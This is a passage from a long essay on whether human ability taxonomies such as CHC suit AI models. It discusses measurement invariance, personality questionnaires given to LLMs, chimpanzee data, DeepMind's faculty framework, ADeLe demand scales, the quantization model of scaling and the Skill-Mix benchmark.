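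Testing several wordings of each question helps, though someone still has to decide which wordings are natural. People are also sensitive to wording, and Jo and Wilson call the assumption of random error only "somewhat reasonable" for humans. Machines differ from people in degree here, and evaluators can reduce the problem without giving up human categories.

Their experiment raises a harder problem for those categories, because the estimate of one skill can depend on which other skills are listed. They gave seven language models eight tasks with reworded questions, then estimated the models' skills from the answers using two lists of skills. With the first list, the only way to account for poor film recommendations was to lower the estimate of social reasoning. The second list also included world knowledge, which could account for some of the same errors, and the estimates of social reasoning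 were much higher. If a human list omits a skill that matters for models, the estimates of other skills will include its effects.

Jo and Wilson also discuss response time, which is relevant to the CHC category of processing speed. A person's response time partly reflects mental effort and deliberation, while a model's depends largely on hardware, server load and network delays. They suggest measuring how much computation a model uses or how much reasoning text it writes, but a model may write more because of how its developer or user has set it up. This is a fairly clear case of construct mismatch, since a model can answer quickly without having anything like a person's mental speed.

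### A set of models as a population

To test for invariance, researchers need a sample from each population. For people, they might recruit several hundred unrelated adults and test each one once. Researchers have no agreed equivalent for AI models, and Sühr and colleagues list how to choose a representative sample among the field's open problems.

One difficulty is that many models share ancestry. The Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking run by the company Hugging Face, listed about 4,500 models, but many were modified versions of a few base models. Suppose a sample contains 100 versions of one base model and 100 of another, and the first family is better at both arithmetic and translation. The two skills will correlate across the 200 entries, but this is little more evidence than a comparison of two models would provide. With only two cases, any two tests on which they differ correlate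 perfectly, at 1 or −1. Even separately trained models learn from much of the same text, so they aren't independent the way strangers are.

Developers also design models with particular benchmarks in mind. If companies work on mathematics and programming together because customers want both, scores in the two will tend to rise together. Factor analysis could then yield a factor that reflects the companies' priorities more than any common process inside the models. Schools can have a similar effect when they teach several subjects together, but developers can design the model itself around a test. Training on the test questions, by accident or on purpose, inflates scores further.

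Finally, it isn't clear what counts as one subject. An analyst might enter the same model several times, with different instructions or amounts of reasoning, as though each version were a separate person. Some studies treat hundreds of runs of one model as a population. Those runs are more like one person's scores on many days, and Schmiedek and colleagues found that even in humans, such scores didn't follow the pattern seen between people. A single model's runs could fail to show the human structure for the same reason.

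These problems make it equally hard to confirm or rule out the human structure in models. Models also change so quickly that factor loadings from one year's models may not fit the next year's.

### Personality questionnaires

Many direct comparisons between people and models have used personality questionnaires, and models' answers generally do not fit the human structure. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) found that models' answers did not vary in the same pattern as people's. Some models gave the same answer to a statement and its opposite.

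In a 2026 paper, Sühr and colleagues found that a question about being inventive was more weakly related to open-mindedness in GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, than in people. Among 470 people, the question loaded .60 on open-mindedness, so the trait accounted for 36 per cent of the variation in answers. Across 100 runs of GPT-4, the loading was .25, so the trait accounted for about 6 per cent. The researchers had to leave out 18 of the questionnaire's 60 questions because GPT-4 answered each of them the same way in every run.

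*Cognitive Phantoms in LLMs Through the Lens of Latent Variables* (Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg, 2024) compared 365 people with about 400 runs of each of three OpenAI models. Scores for honesty and humility correlated with scores for a form of psychopathy at −.57 among the people, but at +.41 across runs of GPT-3.5. The factors extracted from the models' answers were mostly arbitrary. In two of the models, for instance, one factor consisted almost entirely of reverse-scored questions.

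Invariance also fails between models. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) compared four models imitating human respondents, and 16 to 22 of the 44 questions had different loadings in each pair of models.

Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, avoid the problem of repeated runs by treating each of 50 models as one subject. They gave the models 45 questionnaires on topics from empathy to values, and a single dimension accounted for 47 per cent of the variation in the scores. This dimension partly reflected how readily a model attributed feelings and bodily experiences to itself, and partly how socially desirable its answers were. The human traits the questionnaires were meant to measure seem to describe the differences between these models poorly.

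These findings from personality questionnaires are weaker evidence about abilities. A personality question has no right answer, and developers train models in how to talk about themselves, so the answers may reflect little besides that training. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports that models' self-descriptions don't match their behaviour. On an ability test, by contrast, a model that agrees with everything gets questions wrong. Peereboom and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to other traits, and researchers would need to test separately whether ability scores group in models as they do in people.

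### Categories without comparable scores

When invariance fails, researchers can't directly compare people's scores with models' scores, but the categories can still be useful. The imaginary reasoning test had different loadings and intercepts in people and models, yet it measured reasoning in both, so researchers could still use it to rank people against other people and models against other models.

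*Measurement Invariance* (Van De Schoot, Schmidt and colleagues, 2015) reports that strict forms of invariance rarely hold even between groups of people. It describes a study of soldiers who answered questions about post-traumatic stress before and after traumatic events in Afghanistan or Iraq. The questions related to stress so differently on the two occasions that comparing the scores was virtually impossible. The researchers recommended treating the two sets of scores as separate constructs, but they did not abandon the study of post-traumatic stress.

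As an intermediate option, researchers may be able to link two populations through the tests that do match, or allow small differences in all the loadings and intercepts. Whether either approach would work for people and AI models depends on how large the differences turn out to be.

Some critics think psychologists worry too much about invariance. In a 2021 paper on surveys of cultural values, Welzel and colleagues argued that invariance tests can fail merely because one group's average lies near the end of a scale, which leaves scores little room to vary and so lowers correlations and loadings. Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues reply in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research* that several of the critics' key arguments are conceptually and statistically wrong. The point about the ends of a scale still seems relevant to AI, since a low loading may only mean that a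 benchmark has become too easy for the leading models.

A failure at the configural stage is much worse for a taxonomy. If tests that group together in people fall into different groups in models, the human headings don't describe how models differ, though they may still be a convenient way to sort tasks. Even identical loadings in people and models would not show that the two produce their answers in the same way, as Thomson's model illustrates.

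### The CHC taxonomy applied to apes

Psychologists have tried the CHC taxonomy on another species. In *The Structure of Ape (Hominoidea) Intelligence*, Kaufman, Reynolds and Kaufman (2019) reanalysed the scores of 86 chimpanzees on 13 tasks, such as using a tool, finding hidden food and following a human's gaze. They tested several factor structures, including one with four CHC abilities under a general factor: visual processing, crystallised knowledge and two forms of fluid reasoning.

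This structure fitted well, scoring .92 on an index where 1 is the best possible value. A general factor alone scored only .60, but a three-factor structure from earlier research on young children, which was not based on CHC, scored .91. CHC is therefore one workable description of the chimpanzees' scores, but its fit is not much better than this alternative's.

Some of the labels also fit loosely. Crystallised knowledge is largely verbal in people, but in the chimpanzees it covered three communication tasks. Kaufman and colleagues justified the label by pointing out that CHC includes communication and cultural knowledge under it.

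When the same chimpanzees took the tests again about two and a half years later, the reasoning factors did not replicate. The general, visual processing and communication factors reappeared with similar loadings, and chimpanzees who had ranked high on them the first time tended to do so again (correlations of .64 to .75). In a second group of 106 chimpanzees, most of the models, including the four-ability one, produced no usable solution.

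Kaufman and colleagues also compared that second group with children aged two and a half who had taken the same battery. They could not find a factor model that fit both groups, so they compared the variances and covariances directly. These were not equivalent, mainly because scores on the social tasks varied by different amounts in the two species.

The paper still concludes that CHC offers a meaningful interpretation of ape abilities, but it calls for more replication. The samples were small and the individual tasks unreliable. Chimpanzees' scores on the same task typically correlated at only .24 between the first and second testing, so noise could explain many of the failures. AI benchmarks with thousands of questions should be less noisy. But the chimpanzee data also show that researchers can easily find a plausible human label for a factor that does not reappear in the next set of scores.

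## The defence that ability taxonomies classify tasks, not mechanisms

Defenders of human ability taxonomies reply that an ability is only a matter of which tasks a person or machine can do. They can grant that correlations between people's scores reveal little about mechanisms, and that human factors may not reappear in machines. A driving test consists of parking, overtaking and stopping in time, and an examiner could use it on a person or a self-driving car without knowing how either does these things. A list of mental abilities could work the same way.

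### Abilities as success on tasks

Carroll's definition of ability in *Human Cognitive Abilities* suits this reply. It refers to the threshold levels of difficulty at which people, in favourable conditions, "perform successfully on a defined class of tasks". For example, someone given steadily harder number series may solve nearly all the easy ones and almost none of the hard ones. Their threshold is the difficulty at which they solve half, and people with more of the ability have higher thresholds. The definition doesn't specify how anyone finds the answers, so a machine could have a threshold too.

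Somebody still has to decide which tasks belong to the class and which are harder. Carroll relied on people's scores for both, grouping tasks largely by the factors they loaded on and counting a task as hard if many people failed it. A machine can attempt the same tasks, but they may not belong together or have the same order of difficulty for it.

Defenders also appeal to the neuroscientist David Marr, who distinguished three levels of description in his book *Vision* (1982). One of his examples was a cash register. The top level describes what the register computes and why. It adds prices, because addition gives the same total whatever order the goods come in. The middle level describes the representation and the procedure, such as decimal digits and carrying. The bottom level describes the hardware, which may be cogs or transistors. A mechanical register and an electronic one can be identical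 at the top level and differ at the other two.

Ability taxonomies would belong at Marr's top level, but they fit there only loosely. Marr's example of addition shows that one can describe a task exactly without describing a mechanism, because "addition" determines the correct output for every pair of numbers. Few headings in an ability taxonomy are that exact. "Reasoning", for instance, doesn't determine any outputs until someone chooses the questions.

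The psychologist Susan Whitely, who later published as Susan Embretson, offered a way to describe tests without starting from correlations. In a 1983 article on construct validity (whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure), she separated two kinds of evidence. The first, construct representation, concerns the processes, strategies and knowledge that people use to answer the questions. Researchers can study it by altering the questions, for example by adding another rule to a figure matrix and seeing how many more people get it wrong. The second, nomothetic span, concerns how the scores correlate with other tests and with outcomes such as school grades.

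The matrix experiment would work even if everybody were equally good at finding rules, since everybody would do worse on the harder version. Researchers can therefore find out what a test demands without relying on differences between people. But Whitely was interested in the processes inside the test-taker, which the defenders want to leave out. Her method also shows only what a problem requires of people, while the defenders need to know what it requires of any solver.

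### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

Google DeepMind has explicitly adopted the defence. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, divide general intelligence into ten faculties. Eight are basic, and the other two combine them.

| Faculty | An ability that belongs to it |
|---|---|
| Perception | Counting the objects in a picture |
| Generation | Producing grammatical sentences |
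| Attention | Ignoring irrelevant information |
| Learning | Acquiring a skill through practice |
| Memory | Remembering to do something when a cue comes up |
| Reasoning | Drawing a conclusion from premises |
| Metacognition | Estimating how likely one's own answer is to be right |
| Executive functions | Planning a sequence of actions |
| Problem solving | Finding a pattern and using it on a new problem |
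| Social cognition | Working out what somebody else believes |

The list draws on laboratory experiments, brain imaging, studies of patients and computer models of thought, as well as mental testing. It doesn't depend on factor analysis, so the objections to treating factors as parts of a mind don't directly apply to it. However, several of these methods were designed to reveal human mechanisms. For example, Burnell and colleagues separate low-level from high-level perception because there is evidence that, in people, one can be affected without the other. That is a good reason to divide human perception this way, but a much weaker reason to divide a machine's.

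Burnell and colleagues write that their taxonomy concerns what a system can accomplish, not how it does so, and cite Marr for the distinction. They also concede that some aspects of human cognition probably won't matter for artificial systems, and that these systems will probably have cognitive processes that people lack. Some machines can already perceive their surroundings by lidar (measuring distances with laser light) or generate images directly. Burnell and colleagues call their taxonomy a starting point.

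To use it, they would give a system a broad set of unpublished tasks for each faculty. A representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education would do the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools. The system's profile would record the percentage of people it beat on each faculty. The paper contains only profiles of imaginary systems, because many of the tests did not yet exist. In *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026), the company announced a $200,000 contest to create tests for the five faculties with the largest gaps: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition.

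The framework is not entirely consistent with its own principle. Its entry on reasoning adds that automatic pattern matching would not typically count. By this standard, two systems could give identical answers to every question and only one might be reasoning, so an evaluator would have to know how each system worked to tell them apart. Dropping that sentence from the entry would make the framework more consistent, but some readers would then doubt that the entry still described reasoning.

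### How ADeLe rates tasks and models

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) have already applied a similar idea to real models. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* rates individual test questions by what they demand. The collection of rated questions is called ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels". The large team includes Kyllonen and members at Cambridge, Microsoft Research and Valencia. *Nature* published a later version of the paper in 2026.

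Its scales come from a list of 14 abilities intended for people and machines alike. *Identifying artificial intelligence capabilities* describes how Hernández-Orallo and Karina Vold compiled the list from Thurstone's abilities, CHC, research on animals and the main areas of AI. They kept two abilities separate if a system could conceivably master one and fail at the other. Hernández-Orallo gives a strong reason for not simply using a human list: it may group different abilities because they happen to correlate in our species, and separate similar ones because different genes or brain modules handle them in people.

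ADeLe has 18 scales. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and knowing the limits of one's knowledge, and five cover areas of knowledge. The remaining two cover other things that make a question hard. Atypicality is how unlikely the question is to have appeared online or in textbooks, and volume reflects how long a competent person would need to answer it. A nineteenth figure, unguessability, is the chance of getting the question wrong by guessing, which is 75 per cent when there are four options.

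Each of the 18 scales runs from 0 (no demand) to 5 and above, and has a rubric that describes every level with examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o reads the rubric and a question, reasons step by step and gives a whole-number rating. It made 289,944 ratings, covering 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. To check them, five of the paper's authors rated a sample of 900 questions, with three raters per question, and settled their larger disagreements by discussion. GPT-4o's agreement with their final ratings averaged .86 on an index where .7 usually counts as good, and was lowest for applied science (.75). The raters had worked on the project, so outsiders with only the rubrics might agree somewhat less.

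Zhou and colleagues then estimate a model's abilities. Most questions make more than one kind of demand, so they use a question for a given scale only if none of its other demands is at a higher level. For example, to measure how well a model identifies relevant information at level 2, they would leave out a medical question that needs this at level 2 but applied science at level 5, because a model might fail it for lack of medical knowledge. For each scale, they then plot the share of questions the model gets right at each level and fit a falling S-shaped curve. The model's ability is roughly the level at which it has an even chance of success, a modern form of Carroll's threshold.

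Meta's 2024 model Llama-3.1-405B had an ability of 4.3 in natural science. It correctly answered 62 per cent of the 3,785 questions used for that curve. Repeating the 699 questions at level 5 many times would lower this average to below 40 per cent, but the ability would still be 4.3 because the success rate at each level would not change. A benchmark's average therefore depends on how many hard questions its makers included.

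This procedure avoids several of the problems with factor analysis. It uses one model's answers, so adding or removing other models does not affect the result, and neither does their common ancestry. A skill that every model has equally can still appear in every profile. However, the measured abilities still depend partly on the choice of questions. A level-3 reasoning question may also demand level-3 knowledge, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge in the *Nature* supplement that such correlations can affect the results.

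The team profiled 15 models from OpenAI, Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek, including OpenAI's o1 from December 2024. Larger models scored higher on knowledge. Models trained to write out a chain of thought did better at logical and quantitative reasoning and, more surprisingly, at understanding other minds, though only about 300 questions tested that last ability. The ratings also showed that some test labels were misleading. A civil service examination that supposedly tested logical reasoning also made considerable demands on nearly every other scale.

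### How well the ratings predict success

Zhou and colleagues trained a predictor for each model on that model's results for some of the questions. The predictor used only the 19 ratings to estimate the model's chance of answering another question correctly. They compared these predictors with two methods that used the questions' wording, one based on a standard numerical representation of words and the other on a language model trained for the purpose.

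They measured the predictor's success with AUROC, the probability that it gave a higher chance of success to a randomly chosen question the model got right than to a randomly chosen question it got wrong. Tossing a coin would score .5 and perfect prediction would score 1. The table gives averages over the 15 models, with more weight on the more accurate ones. It also includes two tests from the supplement in which the predictor had only some of the ratings.

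| Information used | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 ratings | .84 | .81 | .75 |
| Only the 16 ability and knowledge ratings | .83 | .80 | .73 |
| Only atypicality, volume and unguessability | .74 | .70 | .64 |
| Wording, as numerical representations | .81 | .74 | .48 |
| Wording, read by a trained language model | .84 | .79 | .69 |

On familiar tasks, the ratings did no better than the trained language model, but they held up better on new material. Their predicted success rates were also realistic, differing from the actual rates by an average of about 1 percentage point on familiar tasks and 4 on new benchmarks. Some of the stronger models were harder to predict. For o1, AUROC fell from .85 on familiar tasks to .71 on new benchmarks, which Zhou and colleagues attribute partly to a shortage of very difficult questions.

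This is good evidence for the defence, because the ratings describe questions without referring to a model's internals or to correlations between models, yet they predict which questions a model will get right on benchmarks not used to train the predictor. *Scales++* (2025) uses 16 of the scales for a different purpose, to choose small sets of questions that make testing cheaper.

The predictor learns directly from the model's record, however, and never uses the 18 ability scores. A formula in the supplement tests those more directly. For each scale, it subtracts the question's demand d from the model's ability a and turns the difference into a chance of success:

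σ(a − d) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − d))

The chance is .5 when ability and demand are equal. The formula then combines the 18 chances, together with the chance of guessing correctly, into a generalised mean:

S = [(σ₁ʳ + σ₂ʳ + … + σ₁₈ʳ + gʳ) / 19]^(1/r)

Here g is the chance of guessing correctly, and r determines how much the low values count. At r = 1 this is the ordinary average, and as r approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, which one low value can pull down much further. Of the three settings they tried, r = .25 worked best, with an AUROC of .76 on the ADeLe questions.

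The formula lets a model's strengths make up for a missing ability that the question may require. Zhou and colleagues imagine a model with four abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. They expect the model to fail because its second ability is two levels too low. The model's chances of meeting each demand separately are .73, .12, .95 and .88. If we ignore guessing, their ordinary average is .67 and their geometric mean is .52, so even the stricter mean puts the model's chance of success slightly above half. The formula can still rank questions usefully.

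### What the predictions say about the categories

Accurate predictions do not show that the human-inspired headings are the right way to divide tasks. When Zhou and colleagues merged related scales, such as logical and quantitative reasoning, AUROC on new benchmarks stayed at .75, and it was .74 with only the six most useful ratings. Different sets of categories can contain much the same information, so Thurstone's point about choosing axes for the forces on a particle applies here too. The most useful ratings also differed between families of models.

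Some of the predictive power has little to do with mental abilities. The ratings for atypicality, volume and unguessability reached .74 on familiar tasks by themselves. But the other 16 ratings predicted almost as well without those three, so the ability and knowledge scales aren't just proxies for guessability and length.

The team compared its scales with two other taxonomies, using the same formula. Bloom's taxonomy, which teachers use to sort learning goals from recalling facts to evaluating arguments, reached an AUROC of about .70. A list of six common uses of language models, such as summarising and retrieving information, reached .67. ADeLe's .76 is better than either, but both were fairly easy to beat because neither was designed to list the distinct demands that make a model fail.

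Zhou and colleagues go further and say that their method allows causal explanation, in which a model fails a question because its ability is too low. But under this defence, an ability is a summary of the levels at which the model succeeds. Saying that a model failed a level-4 logic question because its logical ability is 2 therefore amounts to saying that it usually fails such questions. This points to logic rather than, say, chemistry, but it does not identify what went wrong in the model. Kovacs and Conway's complaint about the "illusion of explanation" applies here as much as to the general factor.

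### Levels set by reference to people

ADeLe also ties its levels to human performance. As a rule of thumb, a question is at level 3 if at least 95 per cent of samples of 1,000 people would include somebody who could answer it, which means that about three people in every thousand could. Each further level makes the sample ten times larger, so about three people in ten thousand could answer a level 4 question. For knowledge, the five levels correspond roughly to elementary school, middle school, high school, undergraduate and graduate education.

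This seems to import human difficulty into a scale meant for machines. The team replies in the supplement that difficulty for a fixed population does not determine the demands. This is true of the procedure, since no sample of people sat the test and GPT-4o judged each question from the written descriptions. But it leaves the meaning of the levels rather vague. The preprint suggests that a test of understanding false beliefs might be at level 4 for social cognition. In that test, Sally puts a marble in a basket, Anne moves it while Sally is away, and the test-taker has to say where Sally will look for it. By the rule of thumb, hardly any adults should pass a test at that level, but most five-year-olds pass this one.

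Tests suggest that the order of the levels mostly carries over to machines. For each demand, Zhou and colleagues looked at the questions on which it was at least as high as any other demand. Models did worse as the demand rose on 17 of the 18 scales, all except spatial reasoning, and the correlation was stronger than −.25 on 14 of those 17. These correlations are better evidence than the falling curves, because the fitting method forces the curves to fall.

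The distances between levels are much less certain. Zhou and colleagues want a demand of 6 to be twice a demand of 3, and level 3 in one subject to be comparable with level 3 in another. At best, the rule of thumb ensures that equally few people can answer two questions at the same level. A model with an ability of 4 in law and 3 in spatial reasoning is stronger in law by that standard, but spatial reasoning need not be harder for it in any other sense. Google DeepMind's percentiles have the same limitation. They can compare a system with people, which is what the company wants, but they don't show that its faculties are unequal by any measure independent of human performance.

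### Demands that exist only for some solvers

A task may also place a demand on one kind of solver and not on another. In a memory span test, a person hears a list of words and repeats it from memory. A language model given the same list as text can still use every word while it answers, so it only has to copy the list. The model is therefore doing a different task, even though the question and the correct answer are the same.

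The defenders have noticed this. Burnell and colleagues say that short-term and long-term memory are mechanisms of the human brain and may not be relevant to AI systems, so evaluators should test how well a system keeps track of information over time, however it does so. They also say that if a system can look up a historical event online, a question about that event tests its ability to search, not its memory. They recommend giving people the same tools as the system and deciding each case separately. The ADeLe team considers working memory and processing speed "not very insightful" for AI systems, and ADeLe has no scale for either.

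These answers are sensible, but they save the idea of a task taxonomy by giving up parts of the human one, such as short-term memory and processing speed. Both are broad abilities in CHC, and Hendrycks and colleagues made each a domain of their definition of AGI. Testing people and models under equal conditions doesn't always help either. If people could keep the list in front of them, the comparison would be fair, but the test would no longer measure anybody's memory. Removing the list from the model's input before asking about it works better, because it restores the demand on memory.

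Some demands exist only for machines. Most language models receive text as tokens, which are often chunks of several letters, and Burnell and colleagues link this to the trouble that models have had with spelling. A literate adult can easily count how often a letter occurs in a word by looking at it, but a model that receives the word as a single token has to have learned its spelling. ADeLe's rubrics would presumably give a letter-counting question low ratings on most scales, and so wouldn't predict a failure. The DeepMind framework covers the problem under a separate heading for text perception, which people do only through sight, touch or another sense. But that heading could be added because researchers already knew about the failures, and a list that starts from human abilities can't be used to predict difficulties that people don't have.

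The objection is strongest for memory, speed and perception, where the demand depends heavily on how the solver takes in and keeps information. It is much weaker for knowledge, because anyone answering a question about tax law needs to know tax law, unless they can look it up or guess. Reasoning falls in between, since the same puzzle and its solution may have been in a model's training data. ADeLe's atypicality scale is meant to allow for that, but it rates how common the puzzle is in general, not whether it was in a particular model's training data.

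Even in the memory test, any solver that repeats a list correctly must have access to each word and its position when it answers. But whether that requires memory, and how hard it is, depends on the solver and the conditions. The defence therefore supports a claim such as "this model can repeat a list of fifty words that it can still read", but not the claim that the model has an exceptional memory span. To call one task harder than another for every possible solver, researchers would need a measure that depends only on the problem, such as serial depth (the number of computing steps that must be done one after another).

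## Skill quanta and skill composition as an alternative

A taxonomy for machines could start from what a network learns in training instead of from research on people. In the best-known account of this kind, a model's abilities consist of a huge number of small, separate skills, and larger models do better mainly because they have learned more of them. Thomson proposed a similar theory of the human mind, built on independent elements, but the account for machines also predicts the order in which a network learns the skills.

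### The quantization model

A language model learns by predicting the next token of a text. Its loss measures its error, and is low when the model gave a high probability to the token that came next. Part of the loss is unavoidable, because the next token can't always be predicted. The rest falls as a power law in the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), meaning that each tenfold increase removes roughly the same fraction of it. Yet particular abilities sometimes seem to appear all at once when models reach a certain size.

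Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed an explanation for both patterns. The paper is history by the standards of the field, and the language models in it were small, but later theories still build on it. It makes three assumptions:

1. Predicting text requires many separate pieces of knowledge or skill, called quanta. A model has either learned a given quantum or it hasn't.
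2. Some quanta reduce the loss more than others, and a well-trained network learns the most useful ones first. To know how well a model performs, we therefore need to know only how many it has learned.
3. The frequency with which predictions need each quantum follows a power law.

Suppose that every prediction needs exactly one quantum. The chance that it needs the one ranked k-th in usefulness is

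p_k = k^−(α+1) / ζ(α+1)

Here α sets how quickly the frequencies fall, and ζ(α+1) is the number that makes all the chances add up to 1. Let the average loss be b on predictions whose quantum the model lacks and a on those whose quantum it has. After the first n quanta, the overall loss is

L_n = a(p₁ + … + p_n) + b(p_n+1 + p_n+2 + …) = a + (b − a)(p_n+1 + p_n+2 + …)

The last bracket is the share of predictions that need a quantum the model hasn't learned yet. Replacing the sum with an integral shows that this share is roughly n^−α / (α ζ(α+1)), so the avoidable loss falls in proportion to n^−α, which is a power law.

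With α = 1, for example, the first four quanta serve about 61, 15, 7 and 4 per cent of predictions. If a is 0 and b is 1, the loss is .058 after 10 quanta, .0060 after 100 and .00061 after 1,000. Each tenfold increase in the number of quanta cuts the loss to about a tenth. The model learns every quantum in a single jump, but the jumps soon become too small to notice in the average loss.

If each quantum takes up the same number of parameters, a network ten times larger can hold ten times as many quanta, so the same law applies to size. Michaud and colleagues measured α at about .083 in Pythia, a family of open language models from EleutherAI, so a tenfold increase in size removes only 17 per cent of the avoidable loss. The frequencies also fall so slowly that, on the model's assumptions, the thousand most useful quanta would serve less than half of all predictions, and a million would still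 leave out about 30 per cent. A list the length of the CHC taxonomy could therefore name only a small fraction of the quanta.

Michaud and colleagues first tested the idea on artificial data with 500 subtasks. Each input was a string of ones and zeros, part of which indicated the subtask. The network had to predict whether the number of ones at three positions, determined by the subtask, was odd or even. Networks learned each subtask rather suddenly, starting with the frequent subtasks, while the average loss fell smoothly. This shows that the mechanism can work, but the researchers had built the quanta into the data.

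The pattern was less clear on real text. As the Pythia models grew, the loss on some tokens dropped sharply at one size, but on most tokens it improved at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest that most predictions draw on several quanta. That may be right, but with enough quanta per prediction, the theory can fit almost any smooth curve. They acknowledge that smooth learning might be the simpler explanation, and say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete.

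### Looking for quanta inside networks

To find actual quanta, the researchers used gradients. The gradient for a token lists how much a slight change to each parameter in the network would change the loss on that token. If a model uses the same internal machinery for two predictions, their gradients should point in similar directions. The researchers took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted correctly and with confidence, measured the angle between every pair of gradients, and used an algorithm to sort the tokens into 400 clusters.

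Many of the clusters made sense. One grouped predictions of the next number in a numbered sequence, where the tokens differed but the rule was the same. In most clusters the model predicted the same token each time, though usually for a consistent reason. Other clusters had no coherent pattern.

The theory also predicts that cluster size plotted against rank on logarithmic scales will have a slope of about −1.08. The measured slope was −1.24, and the team put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more. This result fits the theory, but so would many other slopes, so it lends little support. The method also assumes that each token needs only one quantum, which Michaud and colleagues thought unrealistic.

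Later research has mostly kept the idea of discrete skills but questioned how separately networks learn them. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives power-law subtasks from the structure of data, which supports the third assumption, but suggests that networks learn quanta gradually and in parallel. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) describes networks that gradually built up internal features before suddenly mastering a whole task, so a sudden jump in a score is poor evidence that the learning behind it was sudden.

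Networks sometimes need to learn simpler skills before they can learn a complex one, so usefulness alone doesn't determine the order of learning either. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) used four odd-or-even tasks, each on four bits, and a fifth that combined all sixteen bits. Of the 40 networks trained on all five tasks, 27 learned the combined one. None of the 40 trained only on the combined task learned it, even after two billion examples.

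Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, build such dependencies into the theory. A network's priority for learning a quantum is

priority = demand / conditional complexity

Demand is the share of examples that need the quantum. Conditional complexity is how hard the quantum is to learn given what the network has already learned. For instance, a network may learn to compute x⁸ much more easily if it first learns squaring, which it can then apply three times. When Minniti and colleagues trained a network on 64 tasks of equal complexity, it tended to learn the more frequent ones earlier (a rank correlation of −.80 between frequency and time of learning).

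They also trained a Transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, to turn numerals into English number names. They recovered candidate quanta from copies of the network saved during training and used them to build a more readable model that preserved much of the network's behaviour. This is better evidence than the gradient clusters, because the candidate quanta had to reproduce what the network did. But naming numbers is a narrow task with known rules, and nobody has a comparable inventory for a general-purpose model.

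### Arora and Goyal's theory of combined skills

Most questions need several skills at once. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (Arora and Goyal, 2023) represents language as a graph that links each passage of text to every skill a reader needs to understand it. In one example, city councilmen refused demonstrators a permit "because they feared violence." To understand the sentence, a reader has to work out who "they" are, follow the causal "because" and know something about councils and demonstrations.

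In this theory, a model's competence at a skill is the share of questions it answers correctly about passages that need that skill, so competence is a matter of degree. Its competence at a pair of skills is the share of questions it answers correctly about passages that need both.

Assuming that each passage draws its skills at random, Arora and Goyal show that competence at combinations of skills should improve almost as fast as competence at single skills. Suppose a model makes mistakes on 10 per cent of passages, and this rate is low enough to guarantee reasonable competence at most single skills. A better model makes mistakes on 5 per cent. If we join the passages at random into pairs and count a pair as failed when the better model fails on either half, it fails on at most 10 per cent of pairs. Each pair of passages draws on random pairs of skills, so the 10 per cent rate now guarantees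 reasonable competence at most pairs of skills.

Under the scaling laws that Arora and Goyal use, ten times as many parameters and ten times as much training text roughly halve the avoidable loss. A model that is reasonably competent at single skills should therefore be about as competent at pairs of skills after one tenfold increase, and at groups of four after another. These are minimum gains, and they depend on the assumption that texts combine skills at random. Real texts often require the same skills together, although the theory does allow separate clusters of passages for subjects such as mathematics or finance. The theory also assumes that loss falls with scale, so it doesn't explain how a network combines skills.

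### Skill-Mix and the number of combinations

The number of ways to choose k skills from a list of N is N! / (k!(N − k)!), which grows very fast. A thousand skills can form about 500,000 pairs, 41 billion groups of four and 8.3 trillion groups of five. For a text collection of 50 billion sentences, that is about 165 groups of five per sentence. A long passage can illustrate many groups at once, but many skills are rare, so most combinations are unlikely to appear anywhere.

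*Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) turned this into a test. The researchers chose 101 skills that appear in textbooks on reasoning, rhetoric and theory of mind and have a Wikipedia entry or listing. They also chose 100 fairly uncommon topics. They then picked k skills and a topic at random and asked a model for a short text on that topic that illustrated all k skills. One task was to write at most two sentences about sewing that contain a metaphor, a red herring and a modus ponens (an inference of the form "if P then Q; P; therefore Q"). GPT-4 graded the answers, and the researchers checked samples of its grades.

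These were the shares of combinations on which models of that time earned full marks in the best of three attempts:

| Skills to combine | Possible groups from 101 skills | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5,050 | .94 | .53 | .28 |
| 3 | 166,650 | .68 | .20 | .02 |
| 4 | about 4.1 million | .52 | .08 | .00 |
| 5 | about 79 million | .36 | .04 | not tested |
| 6 | about 1.27 billion | .29 | not tested | not tested |

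These scores are now dated, but they show how quickly performance can fall as a task needs more skills, even when each skill is familiar. Some models that ranked above Llama-2-70B on a public leaderboard did worse than it on Skill-Mix. Yu and colleagues suspect that developers had trained those models to do well on the leaderboard's benchmarks.

With only 101 skills, the number of combinations isn't enough to prove that a model has gone beyond its training text. Yu and colleagues therefore estimated how often the skills and topics occur. They left out the 17 most common skills and used a public text collection, since OpenAI had not published GPT-4's training data. On average, they estimated, a remaining skill occurs in at most 1.44 per cent of sentences and a topic in at most .22 per cent. In 50 billion sentences, the expected number with five given skills and a given topic is then at most

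.0144⁵ × .0022 × 50,000,000,000 ≈ .07

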